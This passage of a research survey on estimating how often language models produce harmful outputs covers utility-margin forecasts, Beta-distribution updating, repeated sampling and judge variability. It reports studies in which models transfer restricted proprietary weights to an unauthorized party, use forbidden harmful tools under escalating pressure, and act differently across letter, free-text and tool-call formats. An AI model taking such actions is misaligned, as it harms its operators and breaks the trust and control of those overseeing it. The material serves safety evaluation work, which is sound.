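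Categories such as deception and coercion added little to the predictions based on severity. If training had made one category off limits, its margins should have been well below what severity predicts. The small interaction also suggests that raising the importance of a goal moves the margin toward harm by a similar amount whatever the harm is.

An $R^2$ of 0.558 still leaves large errors for individual conflicts, and their effect on the predicted rate depends on the margin. An error of 2 can turn a prediction of 50% into 88%. Near the bottom of the scale, the same error turns 0.03% into 0.25%, a small change in percentage points but a sevenfold increase in the number of harmful outputs.

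### From a chosen letter to an action

Picking a letter doesn't harm anyone, so Jaipersaud and Creager added a second stage. After the model picks a letter, they ask it in a new message to act by choosing one of two tool calls, one that carries out the harm and one that declines. In the same message, they tell the model that it may reconsider its answer.

A harmful action can come about in two ways. The model can pick the harmful letter and follow through, or pick refusal and do the harm anyway. Let $w$ be the probability of the harmful letter, $q_1$ the probability of a harmful action after that letter, and $q_0$ the probability of a harmful action after the refusal letter. Adding up the two routes gives

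$$p = w\,q_1 + (1 - w)\,q_0 = q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,\sigma(d/\tau)$$

The last step uses $w = \sigma(d/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, set to 0.7 here.

The model almost never picks refusal when $w$ is close to 1, so sampling alone would yield too few refusals to estimate $q_0$ well in those conflicts. The researchers therefore wrote each option's letter into the transcript themselves and sampled what came next. The model took the harmful action in 71 of 2,520 responses after the letter for refusal and in 2,483 of 2,520 after the letter for the harmful action. Adjusting for the wording and order of the options gives $q_0 = 0.034$ and $q_1 = 0.981$.

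In the example conflict, dividing the margin of 1.66 by 0.7 gives 2.37, so $w$ is about 0.91. The first route contributes 0.91 × 0.981, or about 0.893, and the second contributes 0.09 × 0.034, or about 0.003, for a predicted harm rate of 0.90. In 30 actual runs, the model picked the harmful letter 24 times and its action matched the letter every time, for an observed rate of 0.80. A true rate of 0.90 would produce 24 or fewer harmful runs about 7% of the time. The prediction may also be slightly too high, since the ten wordings have different margins and the calculation treats them as equal.

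Across all the conflicts, using two constants, $q_0$ and $q_1$, lowered the held-out log loss by 0.592 per response compared with forecasting the same rate for everything. Letting $q_0$ and $q_1$ vary with the margin, the type of goal and the category of harm lowered it by only another 0.013.

This is an easy test in some respects. The model can see its own answer when it acts, and the two tools correspond exactly to the two letters, so a general tendency to stay consistent with the transcript could produce the same numbers. Harm rates were also near 0 in 62 of the 252 conflicts and near 1 in 135, so only 55 tested the formula at intermediate rates.

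The formula is least informative about rare harm. If $w$ is 0.001, the predicted rate is about 0.035, and nearly all of it comes from $q_0$, which is an average across conflicts. The 71 harmful actions after a refusal letter could reflect a chance of about 3% in every conflict. But each conflict had ten responses after a refusal letter, so all 71 could also come from as few as eight conflicts, and the true rates for the other 244 conflicts could be close to zero.

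### The same conflict in other forms

Jaipersaud and Creager next wrote short fictional situations around 94 of the conflicts and asked for three kinds of response: a single letter, a sentence describing the next action, or a call to one of five tools. In the last two formats, the model can pass the decision to someone else or find a safe alternative instead of causing the harm or refusing outright, so a language model judge sorted the responses into harmful, refused and neither.

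If these outcomes have probabilities $L_H$, $L_R$ and $L_N$, the harm rate is $L_H$. Multiplying and dividing it by $L_H + L_R$ gives

$$p = (L_H + L_R) \times \frac{L_H}{L_H + L_R} = P(\text{resolved}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{resolved})$$

A response resolves the conflict if it either does the harm or clearly refuses. A low harm rate can therefore mean that the model usually refuses, or that few of its responses resolve the conflict.

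The table gives both factors for these three forms and for three mailbox settings. The last column follows the model-weights example.

| Form | Resolved | Harmful if resolved | Harm rate | Example conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single letter | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | Below 0.001 |
| Free text | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 | 10 of 10 |
| Tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 | 10 of 10 |
| Mailbox, harmful action named | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 | 10 of 20 |
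| Mailbox, messages open | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 | 7 of 20 |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 | 1 of 20 |

Adding a fictional situation moved the single-letter answers sharply toward refusal. The line that best fits the 94 conflicts is

$$d_{\text{situation}} = -7.53 + 1.10\, d_{\text{short}}$$

A conflict with even odds in the short version drops to a harm probability of about 0.05%. The conflicts mostly kept their order, with a rank correlation of 0.69, so the short version still helps somewhat in finding the riskier ones, but its probabilities are of little use on their own. In the example conflict, the probability of the harmful letter fell from 0.84 to below 0.001 on all ten wordings.

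All ten of the model's free-text responses to the same situation were harmful, although an evaluator relying on its letter answer would have rated this prompt among the safest in the set.

The wording may explain part of the gap. The single-letter question explicitly describes the harm as transferring proprietary weights to an unauthorized party. In free text, the model described its own action, and one response proposed sending "the Orion checkpoint bundle" to an accreditation panel. The situation states that the bundle contains restricted weights, but the model didn't have to choose an option that said so. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect after giving harmful tools harmless-sounding names without changing what the tools did. Qwen 2.5 32B used them in 48.5% of tasks, compared with 22.9% under the original names.

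Naming doesn't obviously explain why tool calls were more harmful than free text, since neither form spelled out the harm as an option. In the first decomposition, the difference comes from the harmful share of responses that resolved the conflict, which rose from 0.521 in free text to 0.849 in tool calls, although slightly fewer tool calls resolved it. Other models show a similar gap. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat refusals with tool calls on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety when it used tools. In some cases, the gap reached 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat.

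### Why the mailbox rate is so low

The mailbox settings resemble published tests in which a model with an office email account discovers a reason to do harm. The model has eight messages, tools for reading mail and tools for acting. In the first setting, the messages are already open and a note says the harmful action is the only way to protect the goal. The second setting has no note. The third has no note either, and the messages start unopened. Each setting has 1,880 runs, 20 for each of the 94 conflicts.

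The harm rate fell from 0.453 to 0.254 and then to 0.028 across the three settings. In the last setting, 84% of the runs never resolved the conflict. In one of those runs, the model listed its inbox, opened one unrelated message and wrote that no action was necessary.

Unresolved runs explain much of the final drop in the harm rate, between the second and third settings, but not all of it. The harm rate fell by a factor of nine, the resolved share by a factor of 3.7, and the harmful share of resolved runs by a factor of 2.5. The fall in the harmful share is less certain, because its confidence interval includes zero once Jaipersaud and Creager allow for a different selection of goals and harms.

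The distinction between refusing and failing to notice the conflict matters for a developer who plans to replace the model with a more thorough one. A model that read its mail more carefully would probably miss the conflict less often, but its refusal rate wouldn't necessarily change. If every run in the third setting had resolved the conflict, and the same share had been harmful as among the runs that did, the harm rate would have been 0.176 instead of 0.028, though the other runs might have gone differently.

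The single-letter question gives a forecast of 0.375, which is about half the rate for tool calls and 13 times the rate for the unopened mailbox, so no single correction could fix both errors.

These numbers come from one model, so the size and even the direction of each change may differ for other models. The actions were also simulated and limited to a few tools. The judge is a weak point too, particularly in the second mailbox setting, where it agreed with a human reader on only six of ten runs. In some conflicts, the label "harmful" is itself debatable. The design pairs every goal with every harm, so interrupting a test service for ten minutes to keep one hundred people from dying counts as a harmful resolution.

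### Preferences that don't act as incentives

A separate experiment raises a more basic doubt about whether fitted utilities apply beyond the questions used to fit them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, then tested whether offering the models preferred outcomes changed how well they worked. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which winning would fund an outcome, such as saving people from a terminal illness. One version of each prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other offered one it had ranked low. A panel of language models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the offers.

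Writing done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties. The 95% interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so this is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference. Writing done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could vary the quality of their work. When the prompt offered to fund a harmful cause, the win rate fell to 40.5% against writing from a prompt with no cause.

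This experiment measured the quality of ordinary writing, so utilities might still predict harmful actions. In Jaipersaud and Creager's conflicts, the goal and the harm are part of the decision, whereas here the outcome was a prize attached to an unrelated task. The experiment does show that very accurate predictions of one kind of choice can carry no information about another kind of behavior.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a partial failure of the same sort when it fitted choice models to answers about preferences and used them to predict the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the language model itself ended up with. Utilities may also depend on instructions. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues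 (2025) fitted a model of polite speech and found that the value trade-offs shifted predictably when a prompt asked for certain goals to be prioritized.

### Tendencies with a right amount

Harmful behavior can also depend on a general tendency, or propensity, such as how willing a model is to take risks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, gives each test taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$. The probability of a correct answer is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $a$ sets how steeply it rises. More ability always helps, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$ and multiply two logistic curves:

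$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\;\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

Here $r$ is half the width of the band. The denominator makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the adjusted slope $a'$ keeps it near 0.5 at the edges.

One question offers a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30, and a 1% chance of \$500. The second option has the highest average payoff. On a scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With $a = 1$, a model at the middle of the band, −1, always answers correctly. A model at the upper edge does so about 54% of the time, and a more cautious model at 2 does so 17% of the time.

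For a plainly harmful request, there may be no such thing as too much caution. The upper limit then drops out, and the formula reduces to the ordinary exam model. The harm rate would be $\sigma(a(b - \theta))$, where $\theta$ is the model's caution and $b$ is the caution the request demands. If $a = 1$, a model with $\theta = 3$ would have a harm rate of 12% on a request with $b = 1$. Someone who could judge $b$ by reading the request could forecast the harm rate of an untested prompt.

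Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge, but they didn't test harmful requests. GPT-4.1 assigned the bands by following written instructions, and the researchers estimated each model's $\theta$ from about 250 questions per tendency. When they told models to show more or less of a tendency, the estimates usually moved accordingly.

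They also tested whether rating questions for these tendencies helps to predict which ones a model gets right. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On six existing benchmarks, adding these ratings to ratings of required ability improved AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor. When the predictor had seen other questions from the same benchmark, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Halving every forecast would leave AUROC unchanged, so it can't show whether a forecast of 12% should have been 6%.

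### What a share of scenarios says about one scenario

PropensityBench counts harmful choices more directly. Sehwag and colleagues wrote 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources). They paired each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines or financial losses, to make 5,874 tasks. In every task, a model has a safe tool and a forbidden harmful tool for the same job, but the safe tool always returns an error. The model then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages.

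A task scores 1 if the model uses the harmful tool at any point and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the share of tasks that score 1, averaged over the four domains. Under full pressure, it ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 22.9% harm rate for Qwen 2.5 32B is a good estimate of its average over these tasks, but we can infer very little from it about any single task. Each task could end in harm 22.9% of the time, or 22.9% of the tasks could always end in harm and the rest never. A developer would respond differently to these two cases, because only the second has a specific set of tasks to fix.

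The score also combines many opportunities for harm into one result. Without pressure messages, Qwen used the harmful tool in 4.9% of tasks. If every task kept a 4.9% chance of harm at each of the 13 pressure levels, including the one without pressure, Qwen would use the harmful tool at least once in about 48% of tasks. It did so in 22.9%, so repeated opportunities alone could account for its increase if the risk is concentrated in some of the tasks. They can't account for Gemini 2.0 Flash's increase from 3.7% to 77.8%, because repeating a 3.7% chance 13 times gives at most 39%, however the risk is spread over the tasks. For that model, the pressure messages or the growing record of failed attempts must have raised the rate.

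Sehwag and colleagues ran the evaluation three times, and the spread between runs could help separate the two explanations of Qwen's 22.9%. The score would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points if every task independently had a 22.9% chance of harm, and zero if each task always ended the same way. The reported value is 1.2 points, which doesn't fit either explanation well, though three runs give only a rough estimate. Comparing the three results for each task would be more informative, because tasks with intermediate rates of harm would often change outcome from one run to the next.

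## What one sampled response reveals about a prompt's rate

Many safety tests collect only one response per prompt, as Mishra and colleagues did for their 6,000 prompts. How much that response reveals about its prompt's harm rate depends on what the evaluator knows about other prompts. By itself, one safe response is compatible with almost any rate. But if the evaluator knows that every prompt in the set produces harm either always or never, one safe response shows that this prompt's rate is zero.

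### One label with nothing else to go on

Suppose an evaluator samples one response to a prompt and the judge labels it safe. If the prompt's harm rate is $p$, this happens with probability $1 - p$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ is above 0.95. So at 95% confidence, a single safe response rules out only rates above 0.95. By the same reasoning, a single harmful response rules out only rates below 0.05.

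These limits apply equally to safe and harmful responses, but a harmful response is usually much more informative because most harm rates are low. For example, if the candidate rates are 0.001 and 0.1, a safe response is only 1.11 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one (0.999 versus 0.9), while a harmful response is 100 times as likely under the higher rate (0.1 versus 0.001).

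Judge errors weaken the evidence from one harmful label. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, the probability of a harmful label is about 0.011 when the true rate is 0.001 and 0.109 when it is 0.1. The ratio between these probabilities is about 10, compared with 100 when the judge makes no errors.

### Three sets with the same average

Results from other prompts can make a single response much more informative. Imagine three sets of 1,000 prompts, each with an average harm rate of 0.1:

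- In the even set, every prompt has a rate of 0.1.
- In the all-or-nothing set, 100 prompts have a rate of 1 and the other 900 have a rate of 0.
- In the Beta set, the rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. About 62% of the prompts have rates below 0.01, and about 8% have rates above 0.5.

With one response per prompt, an evaluator should expect about 100 harmful responses from each set, so this test can't tell the sets apart. They differ in what happens when the evaluator samples the same prompt again:

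| Set | Chance of harm after a harmful first response | Chance of harm after a safe first response |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Beta | 0.55 | 0.05 |

In the even set, the first response adds no information about a prompt's rate beyond the set's average, while in the all-or-nothing set it gives the rate exactly. In the Beta set, it gives some information about the rate, because prompts with high rates produce most of the harmful first responses.

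The same calculation works for any set. Let $m$ be the average harm rate and let $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ be the variance of the rates across prompts. Then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{harmful first}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = m + r(1 - m), \qquad P(\text{harm} \mid \text{safe first}) = m(1 - r)$$

$$\text{where} \quad r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{m(1 - m)}$$

The number $r$ is the correlation between two draws from the same prompt. It is 0 for the even set, 1 for the all-or-nothing set and 0.5 for the Beta set. If we score a harmful response as 1 and a safe one as 0, $r$ is also the fraction of the way the forecast should move from the average toward the observed score. At $r = 0.5$, a harmful response moves the forecast from the average of 0.1 halfway to 1, which is 0.55.

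### Updating with the Beta distribution

A Beta distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a harm rate. Its two parameters, $a$ and $b$, are positive numbers, and its density is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

The mean is $a/(a+b)$. The rates lie close to the mean when $a + b$ is large and pile up near 0 and 1 when it is small. The correlation $r$ equals $1/(a+b+1)$.

This distribution is convenient because updating it takes only addition. A harmful draw has probability $p$, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $p$, which raises $a$ by 1. A safe draw multiplies the density by $1-p$, which raises $b$ by 1. After $h$ harmful and $s$ safe draws, the distribution has parameters $a + h$ and $b + s$, and the expected rate is

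$$\frac{a + h}{a + b + h + s}$$

The starting parameters therefore act like responses the evaluator has already seen. In the Beta set, they count as one response, 0.1 harmful and 0.9 safe. One harmful draw changes the parameters to 1.1 and 0.9, for an expected rate of 0.55. One safe draw changes them to 0.1 and 1.9, for an expected rate of 0.05. Three safe draws would lower the expected rate to 0.025, and ten to 0.009. With starting parameters of 10 and 90, which have the same mean, one harmful draw would raise the expected rate only from 0.1 to 0.109.

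A prompt's rate can be very uncertain even when we know its expected value. After one harmful response, a prompt in the Beta set could have nearly any rate, because the density with parameters 1.1 and 0.9 is almost flat. A safe response narrows the range much more, but some dangerous prompts also give a safe first response. Of the roughly 900 prompts in the set that do so, about 20 have rates above 0.5.

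Some evidence suggests that real rates are spread like this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) studied benchmarks that mark answers as correct or incorrect. A Beta distribution with parameters $m$ and $1 - m$, where $m$ is the average accuracy, closely fitted the variation in accuracy across questions. The Beta set has this form with $m = 0.1$. Every distribution of this form has $r = 0.5$, because its parameters add up to 1. Wang pooled the answers of models with similar accuracy to measure each question's rate, and found that the rates of better models were more concentrated near 0 and 1.

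Wang had data only on correctness, so harm rates may follow a different pattern. The three responses per prompt in *SafeTune* allow a rough check:

| Model | Average harm rate | Expected share of prompts with any harm, equal rates | Expected share, Wang's pattern | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 46.7% | 85% | 66% | 74.5% |
| Gemma3 1B | 29.2% | 65% | 45% | 54.0% |

For both models, the observed share is about midway between the two predictions. A Beta distribution whose parameters sum to about 2.8 fits both results, which implies an $r$ of about 0.26. For these two small models, one response should therefore move the forecast only about a quarter of the way toward the observed outcome. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 137 prompts.

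### What extra draws add

With one draw per prompt, the share of harmful responses is the only useful information about the rate distribution, and it estimates only the distribution's mean. Any set of results is equally likely under all distributions with the same mean, so no statistical method could tell the three sets apart, even with a million prompts.

A second draw from each prompt does separate them. The table gives the expected results from 1,000 prompts:

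| Set | Both harmful | One of each | Both safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| All-or-nothing | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Beta | 55 | 90 | 855 |

The chance that both draws are harmful is the average of $p^2$ across prompts, which statisticians call the second moment of the distribution. The mean is the first moment, and the average of $p^k$ is the $k$th. With $t$ draws per prompt, the chance of exactly $h$ harmful responses is

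$$P(h \text{ of } t) = \binom{t}{h} E\left[p^h (1-p)^{t-h}\right]$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives no power of $p$ higher than $t$, so the results of $t$ draws per prompt can't reveal anything about the distribution beyond its first $t$ moments.

The mean and variance of harm rates across prompts can be estimated from two draws per prompt, but the shape of the distribution can't. Suppose 18.2% of prompts have a harm rate of 0.55 and the rest have a rate of 0. This set has the same first two moments as the Beta set, so it also predicts 55, 90 and 855 in the table above. A third draw would start to distinguish the two sets, because all three responses would be harmful for about 38 prompts in the Beta set and about 30 in the other. The difference matters to a developer because only the Beta set contains prompts that produce harm nearly every time.

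Treating the observed fractions as the prompts' rates exaggerates how much the rates vary. With two draws per prompt, each fraction can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. In the even set, these fractions have a variance of 0.045, although every prompt has the same rate. The rates in the Beta set also have a variance of 0.045, so the even set's rates would appear to vary as much as the Beta set's actually do.

Counting pairs of responses avoids this error. Suppose three of a prompt's five responses are harmful. Squaring the observed fraction of 0.6 gives 0.36 as an estimate of $p^2$, and such estimates are too high on average. Both responses are harmful in three of the ten possible pairs, so counting pairs gives 0.3. Pair estimates are right on average, so their errors cancel out over many prompts. Wang found that without a related correction, estimates of one such variance were off by about 70% with five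 answers per question on a math benchmark, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Recovering the whole distribution

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, asked how accurately a few draws from each member of a large population can recover the distribution of rates. In one of their examples, someone flips each of many coins that may be biased twice. A quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once on each side. Nearly all the coins must then be close to fair, because a mix of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. A coin that landed heads twice has an observed frequency of 1, but its true rate is almost certainly near 0.5.

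Tian and colleagues measure the error of an estimated distribution by its earth mover's distance from the true one, which is the smallest average change in the rates that would turn one distribution into the other. If the estimate uses the observed frequencies, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of draws per prompt. Tian and colleagues instead estimate the first $t$ moments by counting groups of draws, then search for a distribution that matches them. With enough prompts, the error of this method is at most a constant multiple of $1/t$. Quadrupling the draws per prompt therefore halves the error of the observed frequencies but cuts the limit for moment matching to a quarter.

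Tian and colleagues also prove that no method using $t$ draws per prompt can guarantee an average error below $1/(4t)$ for every distribution. With one draw per prompt, for example, half the responses are harmful on average whether every prompt has a rate of 0.5 or half the prompts have a rate of 0 and the other half a rate of 1. These two distributions are 0.5 apart, so any estimate must be at least 0.25 away from one of them. With ten draws, the lower limit falls to 0.025. For comparison, observed frequencies from ten draws have an error of about 0.12 when every prompt has a rate of 0.5.

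The method can need a very large number of prompts. With $t$ draws from each of $n$ prompts, it guarantees an error of at most $\pi/t$ plus a term that grows slightly faster than $3^t/\sqrt{n}$. Each extra draw per prompt requires at least nine times as many prompts to keep the second term from growing. At five draws, the first term alone is 0.63, which is too large to be a useful limit for rates between 0 and 1. The guarantee describes how quickly the error can shrink, but it doesn't predict the error for an evaluator with a few hundred prompts.

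Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, analyzed a different method, which chooses the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. They trace the problem to F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to estimate how ability varied among people who had taken a short test.

With few draws per prompt, maximum likelihood has the same $O(1/t)$ error as matching moments. Once $t$ grows beyond a multiple of $\log n$, matching moments stops working because estimates of the higher moments are too noisy. Maximum likelihood still works over a wide range of larger $t$, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{t \log n}$, and Vinayak and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In that range, its error is smaller than that of the observed frequencies by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log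 n}$, which is about 2.6 for 1,000 prompts if we ignore the constants.

Maximum likelihood doesn't remove the limit on what a few draws can reveal, because many distributions of harmful-response rates across prompts can fit the same counts equally well. With one draw per prompt, every distribution whose mean equals the observed share of harmful responses fits perfectly.

A recovered distribution doesn't identify which prompts have high rates. Tian and colleagues suggest using it as a prior for each prompt's rate and updating on that prompt's responses, as with the Beta distribution.

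### Judges with the same average and different spreads

The same problem affects language models that act as judges. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (August 2026), Feng, Meng and colleagues studied models that choose the better of two answers. They reworded the judging instructions in many ways and measured how often each wording led to each verdict. They call the distribution of these verdict probabilities across wordings a second-order response law, which is the equivalent of a rate distribution for judges.

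In one example, two judges each choose A half the time. One is equally likely to choose A or B under every wording. The other always chooses A under half the wordings and always B under the rest. If an evaluator repeats one wording, the first judge's verdict will often change, but the second judge's never will.

Feng and colleagues split the total disagreement between verdicts into a part that comes from repeating the same wording and a part that comes from changing it. With two possible verdicts, this becomes

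$$2m(1-m) = 2E[p(1-p)] + 2\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The left side is the chance that two verdicts differ when each comes from a randomly chosen wording. It is 0.18 for all three sets of harmful prompts. Repetition accounts for all of it in the even set, none of it in the all-or-nothing set, and half of it (0.09) in the Beta set. Differences between prompts account for the rest, and their share of the total is $r$.

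With few verdicts per wording, random variation can look like sensitivity to wording. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving a judge identical text under several labels, as if the copies were different wordings, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two verdicts per cell (a cell is one wording with the answers in one order), the uncorrected estimate was 0.041, and a correction based on pairs of verdicts brought it to −0.005. The correction can also change which judge seems more sensitive. In one test, Qwen3.6 scored 0.025 and Gemma-3 scored 0.019 before correction, but they scored 0.005 and 0.018 after it. The correction needs at least two verdicts per cell, so it can't be used on a test that collected only one.

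Lowering the temperature made repeated verdicts more consistent but increased the differences between wordings. When Qwen3.6-27B's temperature went from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated verdicts fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the spread between wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054. This can happen if, for example, a judge at temperature 1 chooses A with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another. These probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.2, and 1 and 0 under greedy decoding, while their average stays at 0.5.

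Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that greedy decoding can also change the average. Suppose a model answers each harmful request with a single token, either complying or refusing, and its harm rates across requests are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3. The average harm rate is 0.33. Greedy decoding turns every rate above 0.5 into 1 and every rate below it into 0, which lowers the average to 0.25. A greedy response can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable without revealing the harm rate users encounter at a higher temperature.

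### What agreement with a majority label measures

Larsen tested how well one response represents a model's behavior on harmful requests, using 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

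Larsen defines the flip rate as the share of requests whose responses don't all receive the same label. With five responses per request at each temperature, the flip rate averaged 7.8% across the four models at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

These figures don't measure the share of prompts with intermediate harm rates. Five responses often miss a prompt's variation, since a prompt with a harm rate of 0.1 gives five safe responses 59% of the time. Some flips come from the judge instead of the model. At temperature 0, at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 occurred because the judge labeled identical text differently. Other flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 responses, 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as refusal.

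Larsen also used Llama 3.1 8B to measure how often a single response agrees with a "ground truth" based on several responses. Agreement was 92.5% across all temperatures, 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.

The ground truth in this comparison is the most common label among a prompt's sampled responses. The overall figure uses all 20 responses, and the figure for each temperature uses five. If 18 of a prompt's 20 responses are refusals, a randomly chosen one agrees with the ground truth 90% of the time. The agreement figures are therefore the average share of responses that carry their prompt's most common label. They don't measure how well one response estimates the prompt's harm rate.

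Very different sets of prompts could produce the same 92.5% agreement. Suppose there are only two labels and every prompt has a harm rate of 0.075. The most common label is then "safe" for every prompt, so the ground truth contains no harm, and a single response agrees with it 92.5% of the time. Agreement would also be 92.5% if 85% of prompts got the same label on every response and each of the other 15% had its responses split evenly between the two labels.

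The single-temperature figures are also somewhat too high, because the response being tested is one of the five whose majority determines the ground truth. For a prompt with a harm rate of 0.5, a new response would match the majority of five earlier ones 50% of the time, while one of the five would match it 69% of the time on average.

Larsen recommends one response per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and more at higher temperatures or when combining temperatures. Three responses brought agreement to 95.1% across all temperatures. The next table shows what three responses would reveal about prompts with different harm rates:

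| Harm rate | Majority of three is safe | At least one of three is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Over 99.99% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 97.2% | 27.1% |
| 0.3 | 78.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87.5% |

A majority vote of three responses would almost always give the same verdict for a prompt with a rate of 0.001 and one with a rate of 0.1, although the second produces harm 100 times as often. Sampling more responses wouldn't help if the evaluator kept only the majority label, because even with 20 responses, the majority for a prompt with a rate of 0.1 is practically certain to be safe.

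Keeping the count of harmful responses helps, but three responses are still too few to estimate one prompt's rate. The observed fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and three safe responses rule out only rates above 0.63 at 95% confidence. Three responses per prompt are more useful across a large set of prompts, because we can use them to estimate the first three moments of the distribution of rates.

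### When one response is nearly enough

One response per prompt works well for estimating the average rate. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) sampled 500 responses to each of 52 prompts. Among responses in which the model didn't mention that it might be in a test, the prompts had an average refusal rate of 40.1%. Choosing one of these responses at random for each prompt gave a refusal rate of 42.3%, well within the error expected from 52 responses. But single responses couldn't have shown that the prompts' median refusal rate was 33.0%.

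If more prompts are available, adding them usually improves the estimate of the average more than resampling the old ones. Miller separates the variance of an average score into one part from the choice of questions and another from randomness in the answers. Sampling each prompt again reduces only the second part. A second response per prompt halves the variance of the estimated average in the even set, cuts it by a quarter in the Beta set, and has no effect in the all-or-nothing set. Doubling the number of prompts would halve the variance in all three.

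Broadwater (2026) argues in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* that testing with few responses systematically underestimates how often models fail. This is true for the share of prompts that fail at least once, but not for the average failure rate.

Broadwater's data show that rates can be heavily clustered. Four models each answered about 225 prompts three times at temperature 0. The average failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures. If every pair had the same rate, only about 63% would have had none. If each pair either always failed or never did, 85.6% would have had none. Some of the clustering reflects differences between the models, one of which failed much more often than the others. As Broadwater notes, three responses can't distinguish a prompt that fails occasionally from one that never fails.

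One response is nearly enough to estimate an individual prompt's rate when the rates in the set cluster at 0 and 1, so that $r$ is close to 1. Greedy decoding produces this pattern, and it also appears in some tests that use ordinary sampling. In one such test, by Jaipersaud and Creager, 197 of the 252 conflicts had harm rates near 0 or 1. An evaluator can't confirm the pattern from one response per prompt, but can estimate $r$ from two responses to each prompt in a sample of the set.

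How well a single response represents a prompt's other responses also depends on the type of request. In Larsen's study, the most common label covered an average of 99.0% of responses to requests about self-harm, but only 56.8% of responses to requests about copyrighted material. However, the study had only 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models vary more where the boundary of harm is unclear.

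How well one response represents its prompt can depend on what the evaluator measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, and sampled 100 responses to each prompt from each model. Differences between repeated responses to the same prompt from the same model accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality, but 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas. One response was therefore a better guide to how original a model's responses to a prompt typically were than to how many ideas they typically contained. Similarly, one response might reliably show whether a model refuses a request, but not how much dangerous detail it gives when it complies.

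Clustering doesn't help estimate very low rates. Suppose 100 prompts in a set of 1,000 always produce harm and the other 900 do so once in 1,000 responses. One response per prompt would sort the two groups almost perfectly, wrongly flagging about one of the 900. But a safe response is almost as likely at a rate of one in 1,000 as at a rate of zero, so it provides almost no evidence about which of those rates a prompt has. For some prompts, Angell and colleagues saw harmful output only after thousands of responses.

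## Reading the rate from token probabilities

A harmful or safe label records only the outcome of one random draw. Two prompts can both produce a refusal even though the model was 51% likely to refuse the first and 99% likely to refuse the second. An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities may be able to distinguish these prompts using one response to each.

### Finding the token that settles the choice

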